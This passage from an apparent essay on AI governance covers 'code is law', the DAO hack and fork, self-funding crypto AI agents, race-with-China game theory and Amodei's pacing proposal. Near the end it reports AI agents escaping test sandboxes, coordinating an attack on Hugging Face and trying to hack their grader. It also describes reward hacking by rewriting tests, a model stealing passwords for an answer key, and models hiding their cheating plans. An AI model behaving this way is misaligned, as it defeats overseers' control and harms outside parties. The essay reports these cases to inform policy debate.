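The slogan "code is law", which cryptocurrency users attach to this argument, came from Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, who disagreed with Barlow. Lessig meant that software regulates people much as statutes do, by determining what they can do. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay published in 2000, he pointed out that the internet's basic protocols move data without identifying the sender or examining the content, which makes censorship hard. Barlow had called cyberspace "an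 act of nature", but Lessig replied that people had designed it and could redesign it.

Lessig gave the example of a website that must keep children out. It could ask for a certificate proving only that the visitor is an adult, or for one that also reveals the visitor's name, address and profession. Both would keep children out, but only the first protects privacy, and whoever writes the code decides which one people get. Lessig concluded that citizens should have a say in such decisions, and that nothing was more dangerous to liberty online than "this faith in freedom guaranteed by the code". He argued that when government withdraws, private interests take its place. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that he was careful to distance himself from the cyberlibertarians.

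Cryptocurrency users turned Lessig's phrase "code is law" from a description into a rule that whatever a program does is the correct outcome, and that no court or committee may change it afterwards. Lessig had used the phrase to argue that the public should help govern code, so it now often means nearly the opposite of his view.

### Why nobody can easily reverse a blockchain

A bank that pays the wrong person can correct its records. A blockchain is a record of payments with no bank in charge. Thousands of computers each keep a copy and add new payments in batches called blocks. Each block includes a fingerprint of the previous block, which is a number that a formula computes from that block's contents. Changing a single digit in the contents changes the fingerprint completely.

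If a forger erased a payment made last week, the fingerprint of its block would change and no longer match the one recorded in the next block. The forger would have to redo that block and every block since. On Ethereum in 2016, computers called miners competed to add each block in a guessing contest that used a lot of electricity, so a forger would have had to outpace all the honest miners combined.

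A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Two people who bet on a football match could each pay in $50, and the program would send $100 to the winner once it received the score. Neither could refuse to pay, and they would not need to trust a bookmaker. But if the programmer had mixed up the teams, the program would pay the loser. A completed blockchain transaction cannot be reversed, even when it results from an exploit, and no controlling authority can simply return the money (Fortune, 2016).

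"Irreversible" is still a slight exaggeration. The record is whatever the people running the computers agree it is, so if nearly all of them install software with a different record, the money moves.

### The DAO

This happened in 2016 to an investment fund called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It had no managers. Investors sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to a smart contract and voted on which projects to fund. It raised more than $150 million in May, as Morris (2016) reported in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*. Its terms made the code final, so no explanation in any other document could modify it, according to Live Bitcoin News' *DAO Attacker Says 3m Ether Loss is Legal*.

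Gerard's *The DAO* records that three researchers called for a moratorium on the fund on 27 May, and that Stephen Tual, of the company behind the contract, announced in a post on 12 June that no funds were at risk. Five days later, news broke that somebody was draining the fund.

The contract let an investor leave and take out a share of the money, but it sent the ether before updating its records. The attacker used a program to withdraw the money repeatedly before the update, while the records still showed the original balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, worth more than $60 million at the time.

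Someone claiming to be the attacker then published an open letter. In the text, preserved in nettime's *Ethereum* (2016), the writer called the flaw a feature and said they had "rightfully claimed" the 3,641,694 ether. Gerard thinks the letter was probably a joke. A strict believer in "code is law" would still find it hard to answer, because under the terms the code was final, and the code had paid out.

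Friendly hackers meanwhile used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether to safety, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether for several weeks, so everyone had until about 21 July to decide what to do. The main proposal was a hard fork, a change to the software that splits the record into an old version and a new one. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the platform's development, Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and that the choice belonged to the community. In an informal vote that counted ether instead of people, 87% favoured the fork, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

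The fork went ahead on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether held by the attacker and the friendly hackers into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners had joined the new version. According to Osterrieder (2025), nobody has edited Ethereum's record by hand before or since.

Supporters of the fork thought it showed that a community can correct its code when the result is plainly wrong. The investor Fred Wilson called such forks inevitable in AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016). The foundation used its resources to support the new version, and Buterin (2016) cited the vote and people's adoption of the software as evidence of consensus in *Onward from the Hard Fork*.

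The minority kept the old record running under the name Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence adopts "code is law" as a principle and forbids anyone to reverse a transaction for any reason. Its signatories asked "who is to say what is right and wrong?" in a global community with many laws and beliefs. They also complained that the foundation had first called the vote unofficial and then relied on it. This procedural complaint is their best one, because a court would have heard both sides, given reasons and let the loser appeal. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published by Hacking, Distributed on the day of the news, had already raised the question of how smart contracts would be any better than paper ones if people could undo them.

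Ethereum Classic suffered reversals despite its rule against them. Osterrieder notes that it had three "51% attacks" in 2020, in which somebody gains control of most of the computing power and can rewrite recent payments. Ethereum, which had broken the rule once, grew into the second-largest blockchain. Its growth shows that users will put their money in a system whose record people have overridden, though it doesn't prove that the fork was just.

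In July 2017 the SEC (2017), the federal agency that regulates American investment markets, reported that The DAO's tokens were securities, so investor-protection laws applied regardless of the technology the sellers used. It chose not to bring charges.

### Networks and agents that nobody is supposed to switch off

Ethereum Classic's supporters call it a "world computer that cannot be shut down", and sellers of decentralised AI make similar promises. Their networks divide the work of running AI models among computers with many owners, which is meant to stop any company or government from shutting them down, though in practice a small group often can. In July 2024 the developers of Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own token for supplying AI services, halted its transactions after a thief took about $8 million of users' tokens.

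The argument that code can replace authorities is most credible for a model that has already been published. Thousands of people may have a copy, and nobody can recall them all, as Hughes expected of encryption software. People who say that AI is already unstoppable are usually thinking of these copies. The argument is much less credible for building the next frontier model, which takes huge data centres that the authorities can easily find.

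Other people have tried giving an AI its own money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, began posting crude jokes and musings on X in June 2024. Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto had appeared in October 2023, started chatting with it that summer. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the chatbot asked him for a computer processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. He called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

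Somebody else created GOAT, the cryptocurrency that made the bot famous, after Andreessen's posts had drawn attention to the bot, Burt Helm reported in *The Information*. The bot promoted the token, and traders sent it some. Daily Dot found nearly half a million dollars in the bot's wallet in October 2024 and attributed the money to those donations. IQ.wiki later put the value at more than $832,000. The bot's income came from one rich admirer and a speculative craze. IQ.wiki also quotes Ayrey's statement that the wallet "is managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity, although headlines described an AI that was becoming a millionaire by itself. BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) warns that many other details of the story are difficult to confirm.

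According to CryptoRank, Sigil Wen claimed on X on 17 February 2026 that he had created the first AI that could pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself "without a human". The project, Automaton, gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet from which it must pay its own running costs. COAI Research's *Position* quotes the project's tagline: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent that makes enough money can fund copies of itself.

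Within days, users had registered more than 18,000 agents, according to MEXC. A token that fans launched under the name of Wen's company, Conway, briefly reached a total value of more than $11 million before falling sharply. These figures reflect excitement about the project, but they don't show that any agent supported itself, as Wen had claimed the agents could. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) describes the project more modestly, as an experiment in which the agent's goal is to cover its own costs.

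People still controlled what the agents depended on. Anyone could download and change the agent's code, but, according to an analysis on the exchange OKX, the services it needed to run were closed and belonged to Conway. The agent had replaced one authority, the bank that approves payments, with another, a supplier that could cut it off. Lessig had predicted this kind of substitution.

Buterin replied to Wen within two days, writing "Bro, this is wrong." EtherWorld describes the exchange in *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. According to ForkLog, he argued that a weak AI running without human feedback produces "slop", because nobody corrects it towards anything people need. Once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, the same lack of correction raises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". He added that Ethereum's purpose is to free people, and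 that building something that acts on its own while leaving people no better off does not serve that purpose. Because Buterin co-founded Ethereum, his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to cryptocurrency.

### Removing a bank and removing a supervisor

The cypherpunks were right about some real abuses. A government can freeze a protester's bank account, or print money until savings are worthless. A payment company can refuse to serve a lawful business or sell its customers' purchase histories. These are all abuses by intermediaries, and a payment system without intermediaries prevents them or makes them harder to commit. Srinivasan observes that the police can force one person to give up a password but cannot easily do the same to millions of people in many countries.

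This protection also means that nobody can correct mistakes. A bank customer who loses money to fraud can often recover some of it from the bank or through a court. Under a strict rule of code, the loss stays with whoever had money in the program when it failed. Without the rescue, someone who had put $1,000 into The DAO would have lost about $300 to the first attacker, and possibly all of it to imitators. Hacking, Distributed points out that the designer of Ethereum's programming language had reviewed the code himself. If he missed the flaw, most investors would not have found it either, however carefully they read.

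Adults may reasonably accept that bargain with their own money. It is a much worse bargain for an AI agent, because removing its supervisor may leave nobody who decides what it does. When two people stop using a bank, each still decides whether to pay, and a court can hold either of them responsible. Investors in The DAO also chose to send ether, whereas the people an agent affects, such as those who receive a fraudulent email from it, may never have agreed to take part.

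Srinivasan's best argument for code also fails for AI models. A smart contract follows written rules, so an expert can at least try to check them in advance. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and even if it gives the same answer to the same question every time, nobody can read its billions of numbers and learn what it will do in a new situation. Automaton's rule that an agent must pay to keep running does not solve this problem, because it tests only whether somebody gives the agent money. An agent that got its money by fraud would pass.

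The DAO's investors got their money back because the stolen ether stayed locked up on the ledger for several weeks and most miners agreed to move it. An AI agent may do harm that miners can't reverse by changing a ledger, such as sending a threat or shutting down a hospital's computers.

People who share the cypherpunks' aims have their own reasons to want oversight of AI. Srinivasan himself says that "a cheap autonomous army of AI police drones" could defeat encryption's protection against the state by going from house to house collecting passwords. Software that nobody can shut down would not protect anyone from such an army, but limiting who may build and command one might. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discusses a related aim he calls "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom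 to act.

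## The argument that rules lose the race with China and protect large firms

The most influential opponents of AI rules in Washington want their own government to win the race with China, unlike the cypherpunks, who wanted software that no government could control. These opponents argue that a country that restrains its developers will lose to one that doesn't. They usually add that the companies warning of catastrophe want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

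### How Vance, Sacks and Trump put it

Vice President JD Vance made both arguments at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to The Spectator's transcript, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and told European governments not to work with them. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. The Daily Signal (2025) reported his promise to keep "Big Tech" and "little tech" on a level playing field. Kowatek's *In Paris,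 JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* reports that he conceded near the end that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

David Sacks had made a shorter version of the argument two weeks earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. He wrote on X that President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had just cancelled, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China would "obviously not".

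Trump called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. His replacement order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". By November 2026 his position was more conditional. Reuters (2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. His objection then depends on how far a rule would set the country back against China, which people can measure.

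Companies use the argument too, including some that want oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

The race argument is also the main justification for one kind of control, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia expected these limits to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025.

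### The race as a game

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, though both would do better by cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set it out this way in *Against racing to AGI* before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper notes that only the order of its payoffs matters, and the numbers here are likewise illustrative.

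Suppose the United States and China each get 3 points from AI when they move at the same pace. A country that races while the other holds back gains 2 more, and the other loses 3. Every country that races also adds some danger, from accidents or stolen models, which costs *both* countries 1 point. The American payoff comes first:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
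| **US races** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back.

Sacks is right about this game, because a rule that binds only Americans makes America worse off. But both countries would be better off if the same rule bound them both. Anyone who opposes one-sided rules for this reason should want an agreement with China, if each side can check that the other is complying.

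The advice also depends on how much harm racing adds. Racing is worthwhile only if that harm is smaller than the gain from leading, when the rival is restrained, or the loss from falling behind, when the rival is already racing.

| Harm each racer causes to both | How long a lead lasts | One races (racer, other) | Both race (each) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanently | 4, −1 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
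| 2.5 | Permanently | 2.5, −2.5 | −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 4 | Permanently | 1, −4 | −5 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |
| 1 | A quarter as long | 2.5, 1.25 | 1 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

When the harm is 2.5, each country wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do so and to race if it doesn't, so inspections are worth more than speed. In the last row, the danger is no worse than in the original game, but a lead is worth only a quarter as much, which is enough to make racing a mistake.

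Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing isn't in a country's own interest. They think supporters of racing overestimate what the winner gets, and that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result. It finds that when the winner gains a lot, players race however large the catastrophe is. This could happen if one reckless country is enough to ruin everybody, because a country whose rival is already racing then avoids nothing by holding back and may as well try to win. The second table assumes instead that two racers are twice as dangerous as one. Much therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the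 danger.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

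Every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival will cut corners if the first figure is larger, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety down to

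*s* = Δ / *e*

or to 1, if the fraction is larger than that. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead is half as large, or the enmity twice as great, the chance rises to 70%.

The formula also shows when Sacks's fear is justified. Suppose the leader's government requires safety of 0.8, with the lead still 0.3 and enmity 0.5. The rival then wins with safety just under 0.5, so the law makes the leader lose the race and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to about 50%. With enmity at 1, the leader would still lose, but the law would lower the chance of disaster from 70% to about 50%. If the law bound both teams, the rival could not go below 0.8, so the leader could take every precaution and still win.

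A country with a comfortable lead can therefore adopt strict rules without falling behind, one with a narrow lead has less room for them, and an enforceable agreement helps in both cases. If politicians who describe a Chinese victory as the end of freedom are believed, they raise *e* and so reduce how much safety any competitor can maintain without falling behind.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams also increases the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams have information about each other. That is a reason to be cautious about publishing exactly who is ahead, but it isn't a reason to avoid inspecting safety measures, and an agreement would need those inspections.

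The model assumes one race with one permanent winner, which favours the case for racing. Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) separates races that end soon from races that end much later, and assumes that developing AI safely uses resources and slows developers down. It is less suited to studying catastrophe, because it assumes that a developer's risk-taking can harm only that developer.

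### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that national security matters and asks whether deregulation provides it. He thinks this policy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", depends on three assumptions: that a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer.

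He has good evidence against the claim that a lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a standard mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly twelve times the private investment. Researchers change employers, companies publish their methods, and the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

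The gap has not closed completely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had put the gap for open models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

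A three-month lead supports part of Abiri's case, since permanently giving up oversight for such a short advantage is a bad trade. It also supports part of Sacks's, because an approval process that delayed every American model by a year might well lose that lead, though a disclosure rule probably wouldn't.

A three-month gap also doesn't mean that a four-month American delay would put China a month ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up is easier than pushing forward, because followers can copy what has worked. If the leader stopped, its followers would soon have to make their own discoveries. Raschka's figure also leaves out unreleased models, so the American lead may be longer.

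The main doubt about Abiri's argument is whether past convergence will continue. His figures describe a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over that research, a laboratory three months ahead could use its better model to build the next one faster, and the gap might widen instead of closing. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the past figures can't rule it out.

Abiri's discussion of the cost of rules relies largely on analogies with electric cars, drug approval and banking. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but that survey was about digital assets, not AI.

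### Three time horizons

Abiri tests the remaining assumption, that racing makes a country safer, over three periods borrowed from Amodei's Senate testimony.

For the next year or so, Abiri worries most about disinformation and cyberattacks. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. He proposes labels that record where a picture came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what people see, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that all three require laws, so deregulation helps attackers. He is more convincing about platforms than about labels, because a foreign spy agency can use a model that doesn't label its pictures.

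Over one to three years, the danger is that AI will help people make biological weapons. Abiri cites a RAND report that language models reduce the knowledge a person needs by giving instructions and solving problems at each step. Here the short lag between American and Chinese models is also a problem for his own side, because an American rule about American models doesn't bind someone who downloads a Chinese one. Some of the measures he favours avoid this problem. For example, a company that sells DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer used.

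Looking more than three years ahead, Abiri considers the argument some people make that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects their values. He replies that being first doesn't help if the builder can't control the system or prevent its theft, and that nobody may be able to recall a powerful system with the wrong goals. He cites the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists who had paused some genetic experiments agreed on safety rules, after which the research flourished. This precedent shows that caution can be compatible with progress, but it doesn't show that rivals will agree to be cautious, because those biologists weren't competing for military advantage.

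The reply about control seems right if the danger is large, and the same consideration changes the best policy in the second table. But someone who thinks AGI will be easy to control will still want to build it first.

### Whether China is running the same race

Sacks's "Obviously not" was wrong about regulation. China introduced binding rules on generative AI in 2023, including security assessments before public release. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called the rules "quite heavy-handed" in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a May 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the race. Abiri, drawing on that paper, reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot Ernie by roughly six months.

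These rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and officials dropped a broad licensing requirement from the draft, partly to help the industry. The rules are therefore not evidence that China shares Western worries about catastrophe. Still, the Chinese government is evidently willing to lose some time, since it delays its own companies to control what chatbots say.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more broadly that Americans describe a decisive race to superintelligence without good evidence that China's leaders are in one. China does compete in AI, and in 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to take "the high ground" in AI's core technologies. But a country can want the best factories, chips and software without believing that the first to build a superintelligence will rule the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that American talk of such a race could persuade China to join it. He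 can't prove that China has no secret programme, because outsiders can't see Beijing's private deliberations, but the people who use the race to justify dropping safeguards should have to provide evidence for it.

### What companies gain from warnings

The argument about motive has a respectable history in economics. In 1983 Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers could sell more liquor on those days. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay and described some AI executives as the bootleggers.

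Sacks directed the accusation at Anthropic in October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders. He said the company had "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

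The claim that rules protect large firms has some merit. Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A bill of $2 million is 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% for a company that earns $20 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. Warnings about AI attract attention and make a product sound powerful, and restrictions on open-weight models would remove cheap competitors. Sacks made that last point in July 2026, when he said in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that labelling Chinese open models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development.

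People on the left also make this argument. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so fast.

Other evidence weighs against the claim that rules protect large firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so most of those duties don't apply to start-ups. In 2025 OpenAI and Google lobbied the federal government for relief from state rules, which is hard to square with the idea that they want regulation to hold back their rivals, although a mild federal law could also suit them. Anthropic also lost goodwill at the White House because of its position.

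The two arguments conflict more than Vance suggested. The largest American companies should fear rules that would cripple American AI, and rules that protect those companies would strengthen the firms most likely to win the race with China. Both claims can be true if rules slow every firm a little and small firms a lot, but showing that requires an estimate of each effect. Sacks's July examples illustrate the tension. He pointed out that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, so protecting competition at home meant welcoming the rival's technology.

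In September 2026, while AI executives were publicly campaigning for slower development, Sacks asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The question is fair, and a company that wants to be believed could do more by itself. But the executives can reply with Sacks's own argument about China, that whoever slows down alone loses, which is as good a reason for a company as for a country.

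If a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence either way, and the danger should be judged on the other evidence. Fear of fire helps sell smoke alarms, but fire is still a real danger. The sensible response is to disregard the company's warning and look to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

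The same caution applies to the accusers. Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors, and many such investors would profit from lighter rules. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it, as Fortune (2025) noted. Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest, but that alone doesn't refute their arguments.

### Thiel's Antichrist

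Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks fear of technology serves a would-be world government. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The Washington Post and The Guardian obtained recordings and published extracts that October. Thiel said people in earlier centuries would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that in this century he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He cited as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

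In Thiel's account, the Antichrist wins power by talking constantly about the end of the world and then offering "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament, in return for obedience to a single global state. Thiel accepts that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI are dangerous, but he thinks a tyranny with no outside world to escape to would be at least as bad.

Without the prophecy, this is a serious political objection to the agreement that would solve the prisoner's dilemma. To stop everyone from building a dangerous AI, somebody has to inspect every large data centre on Earth, and an organisation with that much access could abuse it. But states have set up inspection systems without creating a world government. Inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear sites under other treaties, and they have no power to collect taxes or command armies.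 An AI treaty could likewise limit inspectors to the largest data centres and prevent any single country from controlling the inspectors.

Thiel's story also makes every warning suspicious, however good the evidence for it, because giving warnings is what the Antichrist does. It also leaves out another way that world government could come about. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage over all the others, as some supporters of the race believe, its government could end up ruling everyone without a treaty. In a June 2025 interview for The New York Times, Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use the surveillance and military technology that Thiel's own companies were building. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that.

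## The case for oversight, including from people who want faster progress

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous and that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm delay can do. He still wants AI development to slow down, and explained why in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Other supporters of oversight reject parts of his plan, and some of them are as enthusiastic about technology as Marc Andreessen.

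### The safety case

Amodei supports oversight partly because of how fast AI is advancing. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He fears that this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

His other reason is an incident at OpenAI. During security tests, the company's AI agents broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they were trying to hack the program that scored their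 work. The damage was small, but Amodei estimates that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is better evidence than this forecast, which is his own judgment, and he says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

The attack on the grader is an example of a problem that worries Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

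Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and gives it a point whenever the repaired code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the point by fixing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the point, so if the grading doesn't distinguish a real fix from a rewritten test, the model learns to cheat. Vonk describes a study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. By the end, the model cheated in some way on 40% of its attempts. In simulated tests, it also stole passwords and attacked another organisation's systems to get an answer key.

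Anthropic chose those tasks because they had loopholes, so the 40% figure doesn't show how often models cheat after ordinary training. Stealing an answer key is also very different from taking over the world, and developers can close the loopholes they find. People who share Christiano's worry reply that developers find only the cheating they can see. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to hide its plans and went on cheating. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence that a model no longer needs supervision, though none of this proves that the danger is three years away.

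Amodei thinks more time would help now, although he thought it would have helped little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. The models of that time could not act as agents, and he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile, by the same break-even formula as for Andreessen's charge. The required reduction would probably be smaller in practice, since Amodei does not want to halt training.

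### How pacing would work

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with almost the same access as its staff. They would report incidents and check whether the laboratory keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

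Amodei turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and pace frontier development more generally. According to Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei proposes that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

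The wait is meant to leave time to study each model before the next arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes three months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build its successor. The gaps are then 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and never total more than six months, however many models there are. Nobody could study one properly before the next arrived. A 60-day wait would keep every gap to at least 60 days, allowing about six generations a year at most, and a 90-day wait would allow about four. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26, which is a weak limit, though still more than the law requires. Even a long wait has a loophole, because older models can continue the research in the meantime.

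In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they use it, and an independent auditor would check. The companies would then have to move some of it away from making models more capable. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses for that research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. This is a good answer to Andreessen's charge that delay kills, because patients and scientists would get more use out of existing models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway version of the feedback loop, by a year.

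### Objections to pacing

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is sympathetic to pacing but complains that nobody knows what it means. This lets supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver and lets opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed. The waiting period and the computing cap are more definite, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a new model or as capabilities research, and companies would have good reason to interpret the definitions in their own favor.

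The evaluators may also end up on the laboratory's side. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are in banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed.

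Amodei replies partly that outsiders are better than nobody. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). According to Vonk, the evaluators' contract lets them publish what they find, and Anthropic may remove sensitive material but not unflattering findings. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf is right about a voluntary scheme in which the company picks its own inspectors. A law could fix most of this by letting a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on the industry.

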